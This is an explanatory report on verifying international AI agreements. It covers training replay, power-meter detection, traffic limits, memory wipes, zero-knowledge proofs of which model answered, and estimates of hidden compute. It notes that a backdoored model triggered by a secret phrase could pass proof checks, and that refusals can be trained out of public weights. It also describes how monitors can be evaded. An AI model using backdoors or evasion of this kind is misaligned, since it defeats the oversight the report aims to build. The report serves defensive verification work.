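Some agreements would permit declared training, and a verifier would then need to check that the company trained the model it described. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, and the result might still be inconclusive. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest runs that start from different random numbers produce different weights, and both are valid.

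Short stretches of a training run are easier to check than the whole run. If the company commits to the state of the model at regular intervals, and to the data it used in between, the verifier can restart from one saved state and see whether it arrives at the next. *OVIG* (2026) divides a run this way. A run of 100,000 steps with a saved state every 100 steps would have 1,000 intervals. Shorter intervals let the verifier locate a problem more precisely, but the company has to store more states. Even if the company is honest, a replay may differ slightly from the original run because of rounding, as in inference.

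*ReplayAudit* (2026) tested such a procedure on a small scale. The side playing the company adjusted an existing seven-billion-parameter model in about 363 seconds and sealed its records. A random generator then chose ten steps to check. The verifier confirmed seven before stopping at the eighth, and recomputed 34 steps in all, because checking one step can mean repeating earlier ones. This took about 145 seconds, or 40 percent of the training time, and checking all ten would have taken longer.

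The verifier should need to repeat a much smaller proportion of a long run, because the number of checks depends on the fraction of false steps it wants to catch, not on the run's length. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and the verifier can replay any of them from a saved state. Checking 299 steps chosen at random would take about 0.3 percent of the original computation and give a 95 percent chance of detecting falsification if 1 percent of the steps were false. The company would have to save a very large number of states, so the verifier would probably replay longer stretches instead, which would take more computation.

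A company can also plan for audits from the start. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run designed so that a single device, or a cluster of a different size, could repeat it bit for bit. The run used a fixed order of arithmetic and arranged the training data in one numbered stream that does not depend on how many chips share the work. An agreement would probably target far larger models than OPEN-1B. The verifier would need its own cluster just to hold one of those models, though a much smaller cluster than the company used.

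### Work that the records omit

Records can be true but leave out hidden work. The Oxford device aims to stop the company from getting the results of such work out of the cluster, but it does not detect the work itself. It relies on guards and sensors to make sure that the tapped cables are the only way out.

Cankaya suggests comparing the recorded work with what the hardware could have done in the same time. If the recorded work accounts for nearly all of that capacity, little was left for anything else. But chips serving users often leave more than half of their arithmetic capacity idle because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. If the recorded work accounts for 40 percent of capacity, the verifier has to find out whether the other 60 percent was idle.

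A cluster's electricity use gives some evidence of what it is used for. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a power meter placed outside the chips could detect training hidden in a declared inference workload. Against the strongest concealment method the researchers found, the meter still missed about one run in seven after a day. That method required 93 percent more computation to train the model to the same level.

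This gives a detection probability of roughly 86 percent after one day against a deliberate attempt to hide, and few results in this field provide such a figure. The chance of escaping detection for five days may be higher than the one in 17,000 calculated by treating each day as independent, because a disguise that works one day may well work the next. Someone might also find a better disguise. But hiding nearly doubles the computation, which also helps the verifier because the cheater needs more chips or more time.

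Detecting training is easier than limiting the total amount of hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) found that replaying the declared work barely improved a power-based limit if the verifier had already checked that work's numerical precision. The limit became almost five times tighter if the verifier assumed that any hidden work resembled the AI calculations the researchers had measured. That assumption may be reasonable, but it is about work the company never declared, so the verifier needs an independent reason to believe it.

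### Limiting the traffic

Instead of checking what the cluster sent, the verifier could restrict how fast each part of it can communicate. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack of chips can still exchange a great deal of text with users. But sending an update of one trillion bytes takes

10^12 bytes / 10^7 bytes per second = 100,000 seconds

or about 28 hours. An ordinary data center link of 400 gigabits a second would need 20 seconds.

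| Channel | Speed | Time to send one trillion bytes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One ordinary fast link | 50 gigabytes per second | 20 seconds |
| One rack under the limit | 10 megabytes per second | 28 hours |
| Worst-case leftover for a whole cluster in the Oxford estimate | 5 megabytes per second | 2.3 days |
| Physical leakage of one kilobit per second | 125 bytes per second | About 250 years |

The last row shows why Cankaya does not insist on stopping every leak. Limiting physical leakage to around a kilobit a second is much easier than eliminating it, and at that rate a large model would take too long to leak for the leak to matter.

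One full update would take 28 hours to send, and a large training run normally needs many thousands of updates. However, developers have methods for training across distant sites that send much smaller updates less often. A method that sent a hundredth as much data would need about 17 minutes for each transfer. Researchers have tried these methods mostly on smaller models and with far fewer groups of chips than a frontier data center contains, so nobody knows how much a limit of 10 megabytes a second would slow the largest runs.

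The limit may also be less effective against reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. As *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out, much of that process is inference and needs little communication.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* combines such limits with a router that sends each user's request to a randomly chosen group of chips. This makes it harder for groups to cooperate on one training run. The design needs no replay or traffic analysis, so the verifier never handles customers' messages, but it also has no record to recheck later.

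### Work in small, reproducible pieces

Replay confirms that a program produced an output, but the verifier still has to decide whether that program was training a model. A verifier that owns the replay computers can inspect the program, at some risk to the company's secrets. If the company owns them, its secrets are safer, but the verifier cannot see what ran.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that does not require reading the program. It calls a workload compartmentalized if it breaks into pieces that someone could reproduce separately. The company first commits to a fixed model and its software. Each output must then be reproducible from these with only a small amount of input and limited computation.

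Inference fits this description. A request of a million tokens takes up about two megabytes, and the model stays the same from one request to the next. Training changes the model at every step, and each step depends on the one before. To reproduce a late step separately, the verifier would need the model's current state, which for a large model takes up 10 to 20 terabytes, at least five million times as much as the million-token request. Starting from the beginning would avoid loading that state but would mean repeating all the computation so far.

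A verifier could therefore set limits on input and computation well above what users need but far below what training requires. Reuter and colleagues argue that a data center could not pass their checks while doing a frontier training run, even with training methods designed to pass them. The argument is theoretical, and its strength depends on the size of the gap. If training exceeds a limit by a factor of a million, an error of a factor of ten in setting that limit would hardly matter. Such an error would matter much more if someone found a way to divide training into far smaller pieces than anyone has managed.

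### Wiping the memory

A traffic limit works less well if a rack can work on its own copy of a model for weeks and send the results slowly. To prevent this, a verifier could have the company erase each rack regularly and reload only approved files. A rack limited to 10 megabytes a second can send or receive at most 864 gigabytes a day, so with daily wipes it would lose its progress before it could exchange one full update of 1,000 gigabytes.

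The verifier also needs evidence that the company erased everything. In Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, the verifier sends the machine a starting number from which it must compute enough data to fill all its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows very little time to answer. A machine that kept its old files would not have room for all the new data and would have to recompute the missing parts when asked.

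The deadline has to be too short for the machine to recompute the requested data. Amodo Design assumed a deadline of one millisecond, in which the processor it tested could perform about 40,900 of the necessary operations. It therefore built the data so that recomputing any requested part would take at least 65,536 operations. That minimum would have to be higher for a machine with a faster processor or help from other machines, so the verifier must know what hardware could be used for the recomputation.

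Amodo Design tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. It also measured the method's speed on server hardware with H200 chips. From those measurements, it estimated that wiping the working memory of one GB200 tray, a unit of a newer Nvidia system, would take 43 minutes. Doing this once a day would take up about 3 percent of the tray's working time.

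Disks are much slower. A one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160, and filling it took an hour and 35 minutes. At that speed, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would take about 24 hours to fill. This estimate is extrapolated from a single drive, and filling several drives at once could take less time. The company could also keep the disks outside the racks that the verifier wants to wipe.

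The amount of memory that would survive a wipe is less certain. Drives contain reserve capacity that the main computer cannot normally reach, and by one outside reading of Amodo Design's component estimates, this could leave about 110 terabytes unwiped across a full rack. Amodo Design expects less than one gigabyte to be unwipeable with a minimal operating system. The two figures probably cover different things, since the first includes the drives' hidden reserves and the second seems to concern the software that has to stay in memory during the wipe. If the larger figure is right, many copies of a one-terabyte model could fit in the unwiped space, and a daily wipe would give little assurance unless the disks were elsewhere.

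### Audited company accounts

All of these methods require new equipment or new software. An auditor could start sooner by checking a company's own account of how it divides its computing power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the split between training and inference among the properties verifiers could check now or in the near future, although human-led audits need some access and trust.

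In November 2026, Larsen and Dean proposed verified disclosures of how companies divide their computing power among uses. They estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent, but auditors have yet to demonstrate this against a company that wants to mislead them.

The number of chips that a 6 percent error could affect depends on whether it is 6 percent of the whole fleet or of the training figure alone. Suppose a company has a million H100s and reports that 70 percent serve users, 20 percent run experiments and 10 percent train new models. If the error is 6 percent of the fleet, 60,000 chips could be in the wrong category. At Shavit's speed, they could perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, more than any of the training limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. If the error is 6 percent of the training figure, it covers 6,000 chips and about 2 × 10^26 FLOP a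 year, which still exceeds several of those limits.

For some rules, either error would be acceptable. If governments wanted to limit training to about a tenth of a company's computing power, the larger error would put the true share at 16 percent at most, and training would still be far slower than if the company used all its computing power. A ban on individual training runs above a certain size needs much greater precision, because a forbidden run could take up only a small percentage of a large fleet's computing power.

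Auditors and companies would also have to agree on the categories. During reinforcement learning, a model may spend most of its computing power generating answers, which looks like serving users. An honest company could record that work as either inference or training, and the difference could easily be larger than 6 percent. An auditor can measure the error only once the rules specify how to classify such work.

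The 6 percent error also does not cover hidden clusters, whether a declared training run followed safety rules, or what happened to the weights afterwards. Nor does it mean that an auditor has a 94 percent chance of catching a forbidden run.

An auditor who reviews a company's accounts every three months could also discover a forbidden run well after Shavit's 30-day deadline, but quarterly reviews would be frequent enough for a rule about average use over a year.

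## What can be shown about model weights

Replay can show that a cluster ran a declared model on the requests a verifier sampled. If the verifier then tells a government that "the weights are verified", that could mean any of four things, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

| Claim | Main method | Strongest conclusion available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This is the approved model | A fingerprint of the weights, with replay or a cryptographic proof | The approved weights produce these particular answers |
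| Only declared sites hold it | Strong security and a limit on outgoing data | At most a stated amount of data left a monitored site after a stated date |
| A given copy is gone | Erasing or destroying the device while inspectors watch | This device no longer holds the copy |
| No other copy exists | No direct method | Nobody has found another copy, and only so many unmonitored chips could run one |

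### Proving which model answered

To confirm that a model is the approved one, the verifier first needs a commitment to its weights. The developer provides this by hashing the weight file during the safety tests and giving the verifier the hash. If inspectors are later allowed to open the file, they can hash it again and compare the two hashes.

But companies don't want foreign inspectors reading their most valuable file, and finding the right file on a disk does not show that the cluster uses it to answer users. Replay can show what the cluster uses, but it needs computers that both sides trust. A cryptographic proof of inference would remove that need. The company keeps its weights and proves mathematically that the model it committed to produces a given answer to a given question. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing else about the weights.

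Greatly simplified, such a proof works like this:

1. The company's software records every arithmetic step of running the model on the question.
2. It combines the steps into a polynomial that is zero everywhere if all of them are correct, and commits to the result.
3. The verifier checks the polynomial at random points. In practice, software derives the points from the commitment, so the company cannot choose them.

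If any step is wrong, the polynomial is not zero everywhere. A nonzero polynomial of degree 999 equals zero at no more than 999 points. If the verifier picks from 2,000 points, each check has at least a 50 percent chance of exposing the error, and the chance that a false record survives 40 independent checks is below one in a trillion. This method takes far less work for the verifier than running the model would, but far more for the company.

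In Cankaya's system for monitoring clusters, replay is the main plan and zero-knowledge proofs are Cankaya's backup, to adopt if they mature.

### FlashProve

They have since come much closer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that Anthropic built with researchers from several universities and companies. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are used for each token.

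The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second, which takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as processing the same text normally, depending on the comparison. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

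A verifier needs proofs for only a sample of answers, and the company can produce them after it has answered. Proving every answer would be impractical because it would multiply the company's computing bill by 70. FlashProve can prove a batch of 24 requests in about 224 seconds. At that rate, a single H100, a negligible part of a 200,000-chip fleet, could prove 3,000 requests in under eight hours. As with replay, if all 3,000 randomly sampled requests passed, the verifier would have 95 percent confidence that no more than 0.1 percent of that day's requests would fail the same check.

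This calculation assumes short requests and a model like Maverick. FlashProve is currently limited to 1,024 tokens, and real conversations often run well past that. It also works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their network for each token. Longer requests and larger models would raise the cost, but with sampling it could rise a lot and still be acceptable.

Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes. To keep the weights hidden, the company can use each commitment for only about 16 million requests. At 3,000 proofs a day, a commitment would last around 15 years.

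### Why none of the 192 replies matched

The larger difficulty is that FlashProve does not prove the computations AI companies normally run. A proof needs exact integers, while ordinary AI software uses floating-point numbers, whose rounding differences also complicate replay. FlashProve therefore replaces the model with an integer-only version that closely resembles the original but sometimes picks a different token.

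Anthropic's researchers checked 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software to see whether each token was the one that the integer version scored highest at that position. None of the replies passed at every position, according to Ticong in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*.

Small differences are enough to explain this. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a paper on a competing system, cites FlashProve's own measurements on two sets of text, where the integer version's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions. If the rate is 6.8 percent and positions are independent, the chance that a reply of *n* tokens matches throughout is

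0.932^*n*

The chance that a whole reply matches is about 24 percent for 20 tokens, so 47 of 192 replies should match. For 100 tokens it is about 0.09 percent, or 0.17 expected matches. These figures assume that token positions are independent, which they are not, and models may agree more often on chatbot replies than on the encyclopedia articles in the test. Still, honest replies of 100 tokens or more should produce about zero matches, so a verifier who treated a failed match as evidence of cheating would accuse honest companies.

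One remedy is to serve the integer version to users, so that the model they get is the one in the proof. Solberg took this approach with Sable, which can prove an entire reply, including the random choices that make a chatbot's answers vary. On two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the integer version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A company might accept that loss, but it would have to replace the software it uses to serve customers. Sable is also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, which a verifier taking 3,000 a day would reach within a week. Solberg therefore recommends it for models whose weights are already public.

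The other remedy is to tolerate small differences, as FlashProve does with an optional policy that checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Tolerance works reasonably well against crude substitution. Suppose the claimed model would disagree at 8 percent of positions and a cheaper model at 12 percent. Over 1,000 tokens, the claimed model's measured rate would fall within about 1.7 percentage points of 8 percent in 95 percent of cases, so the cheaper model would usually be detectable.

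A small, deliberate change to the approved model would go unnoticed. For example, if someone retrained the model to behave differently only in response to a secret phrase, the overall rate might rise by a tenth of a point or less, while the honest rate itself differed by 2.6 points between the two sets of text.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a method that works with the company's existing floating-point software. The company records its calculations and later proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct to within normal rounding error. The guarantee depends on how much error the verifier allows. At Song's default settings, a company could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth takes 2,073 samples per proof instead of 315, and about 6.6 times the work.

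### What a passing proof leaves open

The verifier also has to know which model the fingerprint belongs to. Ticong points out that customers need to get the commitment from someone they trust, because a company could commit to the wrong model and then truthfully prove that it serves that model. For a published model, anyone can download the weights and recompute Sable's fingerprint. For a secret model, safety testers could demand proofs during their tests, which would tie the results to the same commitment the verifier uses later.

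Even then, the proof only connects an answer to a model, and testers have to judge whether that model is safe. If they missed a dangerous ability, the company can still prove that it serves the model they tested. Weights that behaved well in the tests may also behave badly under other hidden instructions, so Song would have companies commit to their hidden instructions as well as the weights.

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists, as one possible use, enforcing a rule that companies serve only approved models. Proofs could support such a rule, but they cover only the answers that the verifier knows about. The verifier would also need traffic records to show that there were no others.

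A proof also does not reveal where the computation took place. Song describes the result as evidence that the company has a valid record of the calculation, whichever chip produced it. A company with one copy of the weights in a declared data center and another in a secret one could use either to make the proof, and the verifier would receive a valid 19-megabyte file in both cases.

Some doubt also remains about the software. The researchers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is secure, and the slow verifier written in Lean has given the same result as the fast one on every test. But Help Net Security notes that the team does not promise that the published paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. Infobae adds that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights. These problems are ordinary for a prototype,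 and engineers can probably fix them.

### How well a site can hold its weights

To claim that a model exists only at declared sites, a verifier would need evidence that nobody has taken it elsewhere. Protection against this is usually described using five security levels for AI developers, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined in a 2024 report for the RAND Corporation. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 5 should withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The report identified 38 distinct attack methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

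*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, is a first version of a standard for level 5. Foresight Institute's profile of the lead author, *Lisa Thiergart*, describes a task force that wants leading developers to be protected against state attacks by 2028, which suggests they aren't now. Developers do not publish their security levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, said some weights were still on researchers' laptops, though this was becoming less common.

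Attackers have improved too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in a widely used hacking benchmark. A criminal group with such a model might carry out attacks that required a state's resources in 2024. If so, defenses that qualified for a level 3 rating then may now qualify only for a lower one.

For an international agreement, the bigger problem is that the levels rate how well a developer can keep thieves out. A verifier also has to consider that the developer, or its government, might remove a copy on purpose. Even a level 5 rating doesn't rule this out, because the company itself controls access to the weights.

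Encryption could help if the company did not have sole control of the keys. Anthropic has described protecting weights with servers that must prove they are running trusted software before they can read encrypted data. If the verifier and the company each held half of the key, and only approved servers could combine the halves, a copy of the encrypted file could not be decrypted on any other server. This would work only if the company had never kept an unencrypted copy and could not extract the combined key from the hardware.

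### Limits on outgoing data

The verifier can instead limit how fast data leaves the site, so that removing the file would take too long. If a model takes up *S* bits and a site can leak at most *r* bits a second, a full copy needs at least *S*/*r* seconds to get out. At 1,000 bits a second, one terabyte would take about 250 years.

The time is much shorter if the model is smaller or the company can use several sites at once.

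| Situation, with a limit of 1,000 bits a second per site | Time to remove one copy |
| --- | --- |
| One terabyte through one site | About 250 years |
| 400 billion parameters at 4 bits each (200 gigabytes) through one site | About 51 years |
| The same 200 gigabytes, in pieces through 50 sites | About one year |

Inspectors would still have time to discover a leak that takes a year, but such a leak is no longer practically impossible. A verifier should therefore set a single combined limit for all the sites that hold a model.

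The limit can apply only to data the verifier cannot account for. A site that writes a million tokens a second for its users, at about two bytes each, legitimately sends out two megabytes a second. If the company could disguise weights as answers, it could send out a terabyte of them in under six days. The verifier has to rule this out by replaying the answers or checking proofs of them.

Guards have to search people leaving the building, because someone could carry out the whole model on a drive in a coat pocket even if engineers had nearly eliminated electronic leaks. A one-terabyte drive carried out once a day moves an average of 93 million bits a second, 93,000 times the limit of 1,000 bits a second.

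If all of this works, the verifier can state an upper bound on how much data has leaked. If monitoring starts before a training run and continues for 90 days, then at a maximum of 1,000 bits a second, no more than 972 megabytes could have leaked, about 0.1 percent of a one-terabyte model. This bound does not cover imitation, in which a competitor can train a new model on the answers of an existing one and end up with similar abilities but a completely different file.

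### Erasing one device

An agreement might require a company to delete a forbidden model. Software that reports a successful deletion is poor evidence, because the company controls the software. A proof of erasure, like the memory wipes described earlier, relies instead on the device's limited capacity. The verifier fills the device with random data, which nobody can compress, and then checks that all of it is there.

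The verifier can check by sending a new random number and asking for a hash of that number together with the device's entire contents. A device that had deleted 10 bytes of the random data to keep 10 bytes of the old model would have to guess 80 bits to produce the right hash. The device must have no connection to other machines during the test, or it could store the random data elsewhere and fetch it when asked.

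If the device can hold *M* bytes and the verifier fills *R* of them, up to *M* − *R* bytes of old data can survive. Suppose a drive sold as one terabyte actually holds 1,070 gigabytes, because the manufacturer included spare capacity to replace worn-out sections. Filling the advertised terabyte would leave room for 70 gigabytes, more than a third of a 200-gigabyte model. Such reserves are partly responsible for the problem of wiping whole racks described earlier.

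Watching someone shred a disk is usually simpler than settling whether it has hidden capacity, and a new drive is cheap at the price used earlier for storing records, €500 for 28 terabytes. Shredding AI chips would be far too expensive, but their working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off.

Evidence of deletion covers only one device at one time. The company could have copied the file before the inspectors arrived, and could load it again after they left. Deletion is therefore most useful together with evidence about custody. If monitoring has covered a model since its training and logs account for every copy, destroying the devices that hold those copies is good evidence that none remain. If the model first spent two years on unmonitored company servers, destroying the known copies shows mainly that the company was willing to cooperate.

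### The copy nobody declared

Suppose a company declares three copies of a model and inspectors find all three, intact and in the right places. The inspectors would see the same thing at the declared sites whether or not there was a fourth copy on a drive in a safe elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, an observation that is equally likely either way leaves the odds unchanged. A verifier who thought there was a 20 percent chance of a secret copy before the visit should still think so afterwards.

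Secret copying might leave a trace, such as an unexplained log entry. If inspectors had a 10 percent chance of finding such a trace when a secret copy existed, a clean inspection would lower the verifier's estimate of the probability that a copy exists from 20 percent to about 18 percent. Visiting the same sites more often would help little, since inspectors would mostly be examining the same logs.

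The same kind of inspection is far more informative for chips than for model weights, because diverting a chip leaves a shortage in the records, while copying a file leaves the original in place.

Searching beyond the declared sites does not solve the problem either. A 28-terabyte drive can hold 140 copies of a 200-gigabyte model and fits in a desk drawer. Inspectors could search computers for a file with the right fingerprint, but an owner could defeat the search by changing one number in the weights or by encrypting the file, which would make it look like random data.

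The best evidence that no secret copy of a model exists would come from monitoring every exit from the training site from the first day of training. Any secret copy would have had to pass through one of those exits, and the verifier can judge how likely that is. Scher and Thiergart regard strong security that keeps weights inside a closely monitored data center as a promising way to watch every running copy of a model. Verifiers can't do anything similar for models that companies trained before any agreement, because nobody can reconstruct everywhere those files have been.

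People can also provide evidence that inspections cannot. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, including those about models. If 50 people knew of a secret copy and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 39 percent. A careful government would tell far fewer people, and if only five knew, the chance would be about 5 percent.

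A verifier can also limit what a secret copy could do, because running a model takes chips. In the earlier example of a country whose records list 1.35 million H100s, up to about 21,800 might be missing. Anthropic ran Maverick on eight H100s in its comparison with ordinary software, so at that size the missing chips could run at most about 2,700 copies at once. This bound is useful against large-scale secret use but offers little protection against a single running copy, since eight chips are fewer than the smallest group that any proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would monitor.

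### Weights that anyone can download

The weights that Anthropic used to test FlashProve are a compressed version of Meta's model, released by a third party, and anyone can download them. For a model like this, a verifier can be almost certain that the fourth claim is false, because other copies exist and nobody has a complete list of them. The claim that only declared sites hold the model is false for the same reason. Inspectors can still confirm that a particular disk is empty, but its owner can download the weights again afterwards.

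Once a model's weights are published, identity is the only claim about them that can still be verified, and it becomes easier to check because anyone can compute the fingerprint. A government could still require a company to prove that it serves an approved public model unchanged, but it could not stop others from altering their own copies, for example by training away the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests.

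Publication is also irreversible. If someone steals a closed model and posts it online, deleting the original post does not remove the copies people have already made. An agreement that relied on keeping that model within declared sites would then have to rely on controlling the chips that can run it.

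## Expert judgements of what a whole system would miss

Engineers can test a network tap or a memory wipe on real machines, but not a complete verification system, because no two countries have ever verified an AI agreement. Any estimate of how much computing power such a system would miss is therefore a matter of judgement.

To reach an expert judgement, analysts usually interview people who know about chips, smuggling or intelligence, write down what they assume each government will do, and then state a range. An 80 percent range means they see an 80 percent chance that the true value lies inside it, usually with a 10 percent chance that it lies above and a 10 percent chance that it lies below. Two careful analysts can read the same documents and give different ranges without either making an identifiable mistake.

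Some groups also run tabletop exercises, in which people play governments or companies and react to each other's moves. These exercises are good for finding moves the organizers had not thought of, but bad for estimating probabilities. If eight of ten teams playing China manage to hide chips, the organizers have learned some ways of hiding them, but the 80 percent success rate depends on who played and on the rules.

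The fullest attempt at such a judgement is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues published in July 2026. It presents a proposal called Plan A as a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way, and nobody builds it until 2040. The group drew on tabletop exercises, experience at OpenAI, and conversations with AI company staff, policymakers and national security experts.

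Larsen and colleagues chose a story because they think most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. Writing such a story is a reasonable way to find missing steps but a poor way to judge how likely success is, since each added detail makes a story less probable and often more convincing. The group does not expect governments to adopt Plan A, but it does predict what would happen if they did. The plan's coverage figures are therefore forecasts that assume adoption.

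### What Plan A would register and inspect

Under the plan, chip factories, the companies that buy AI chips and the data centers that house them would all register with their governments and accept inspections. Buyers would need further permission to resell the chips. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, lists these rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* and compares them to American rules for addictive medicines, which also cover factories and pharmacies.

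The two governments would first locate all existing chips, using customer records and the visibility of large data centers. They would then move the chips to licensed sites that the other side's auditors could enter. Developers would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and would have to show that they run the code they claim to. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to prepare. That technology is largely the traffic limits, replay and memory wipes described earlier, most of which are still prototypes.

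Phones and ordinary computers would stay outside the register. Alexander reports the plan's estimate that a cheater would have to link 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and ordinary computers to train one frontier model, which a government could hardly do in secret. The largest training run so far on scattered hardware reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. The plan proposes considering limits or redesigned consumer chips if production is heading for twice its current level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates. The percentages below therefore leave out hardware that could start to matter before 2040.

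### 98.5 percent of which chips

Alexander reports that the group behind the plan thinks it could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The group's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80 percent probability, that China could secretly obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power by the start of the deal. A reader quotes this estimate in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the group, and gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

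In its scenario, AI Futures Project puts the world's stock at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. A median of 1.5 million is 0.75 percent of that. If the stock had doubled by the time the deal began, the median would be under 0.4 percent of it.

| Part of the estimate | Share of world computing power missed | Share tracked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic end | 0.1% | 99.9% |
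| Median, with a stock of 200 million | 0.75% | 99.25% |
| Pessimistic end | 1.4% | 98.6% |
| Alexander's figure | 1.5% | 98.5% |

Alexander's figure is thus slightly worse than the pessimistic end of the range. A cautious government could sensibly use it, but it is not the group's central estimate.

A larger problem is Alexander's conclusion that the United States could be confident of seeing at least 98.5 percent of China's chips. The range describes hidden chips as a share of the world's computing power, and China owns only a small part of that. By ChinaTalk's count, China owned about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9 percent of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If China had hidden 1.5 percent of the world's total, it would have hidden 300,000, or about 17 percent of its own stock,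 and the United States could have accounted for only 83 percent. China's share may well be different in 2029, but 1.5 percent of the world's total would still be more than 1.5 percent of China's chips unless China owned every AI chip in the world.

Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of a podcast about the plan, give another figure, that about 99 percent of AI computing power sits in large data centers that their owners could declare. They also include an estimate that monitoring equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. The 99 percent figure applies when nobody has much reason to hide chips, and it could fall once a government decides to cheat.

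### The conditions attached to the range

The supplement's estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal. But a government that expected a treaty could start earlier, when fewer people were watching, and American officials could make mistakes. Either would probably raise the hidden share, and the 80 percent range accounts for neither.

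The estimate also assumes that China attempts a large covert project. If a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance of an attempt, its best single guess is that there is no such project, but it still has to plan for a 30 percent chance of one with around 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The probability-weighted average, 450,000, is far from the expected size in either case.

Finally, the estimate covers what China could obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, though the United States might have plenty of ambiguous evidence. In a reply under *Additional research for Plan A*, the group adds that the 1.5 million figure does not account for detection. This most likely means that the range covers chips China obtains at the start and leaves out the chance that someone discovers the project once it is running.

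Another reader, commenting on the plan's announcement, quotes the plan's phrase "99.99% confidence that 99.9% of the compute was verified". Here 99.9 percent is the coverage and 99.99 percent is the confidence in it. But in the covert-project estimate, 99.9 percent coverage is the optimistic end of an 80 percent range, which normally means about a 10 percent chance of doing that well or better. Both statements can be right only if they describe different things. The quoted line may refer to a later year in the story, or only to computing power at declared sites.

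### A small share of a large stock

Any of these shares would be enough for a large training run. The last column below shows how much the hidden chips could compute in a year at the speed Shavit assumed.

| Share hidden | Of 20 million (sold by end of 2025) | Of 200 million (Plan A's 2029) | FLOP in a year, 2029 stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 200,000 | 6 × 10^27 |
| 0.75% | 150,000 | 1.5 million | 5 × 10^28 |
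| 1.4% | 280,000 | 2.8 million | 9 × 10^28 |

Even in the most favorable row, a covert project could use about six times the highest training limit in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, 10^27 FLOP. A system that tracked 99.9 percent of the world's chips could not enforce any of those limits against a state that put the remaining 0.1 percent in one project. The median is also large by the standards of today's companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

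Plan A treats this as less of a problem than a treaty negotiator would, because it is concerned mostly with relative size. It aims to keep a covert project from overtaking the open ones, which would have well over 98 percent of the world's chips and would keep getting more. Alexander reports Plan A's calculation that a hidden project with the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That calculation offers no reassurance about a rule that bans a certain kind of model outright, because a cheater would need to succeed only once and would not have to overtake anyone.

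A covert project's share of all chips depends on the total stock as well as on how many chips it hides. A critic proposed destroying chip factories and much of the existing stock instead of monitoring them. AI Futures Project replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a covert project with 100,000 chips would matter more in a world without much other computing power. Those chips would be 0.05 percent of a stock of 200 million, but 0.5 percent of what remained if governments had destroyed nine-tenths of it.

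*Additional research for Plan A* attributes to Tom Davidson the objection that the plan lets countries build huge numbers of chips and relies on rules to keep those chips from being used for dangerous research. If the deal collapsed, the owners could quickly redirect them, and the 98.5 percent of chips the system covers would then be a bigger problem than the 1.5 percent it misses.

### Feasible under worse assumptions

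Plan A's range assumes that American officials are competent. Harack and colleagues instead made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics when they analyzed several possible agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They still found that states could make data-center verification work within years.

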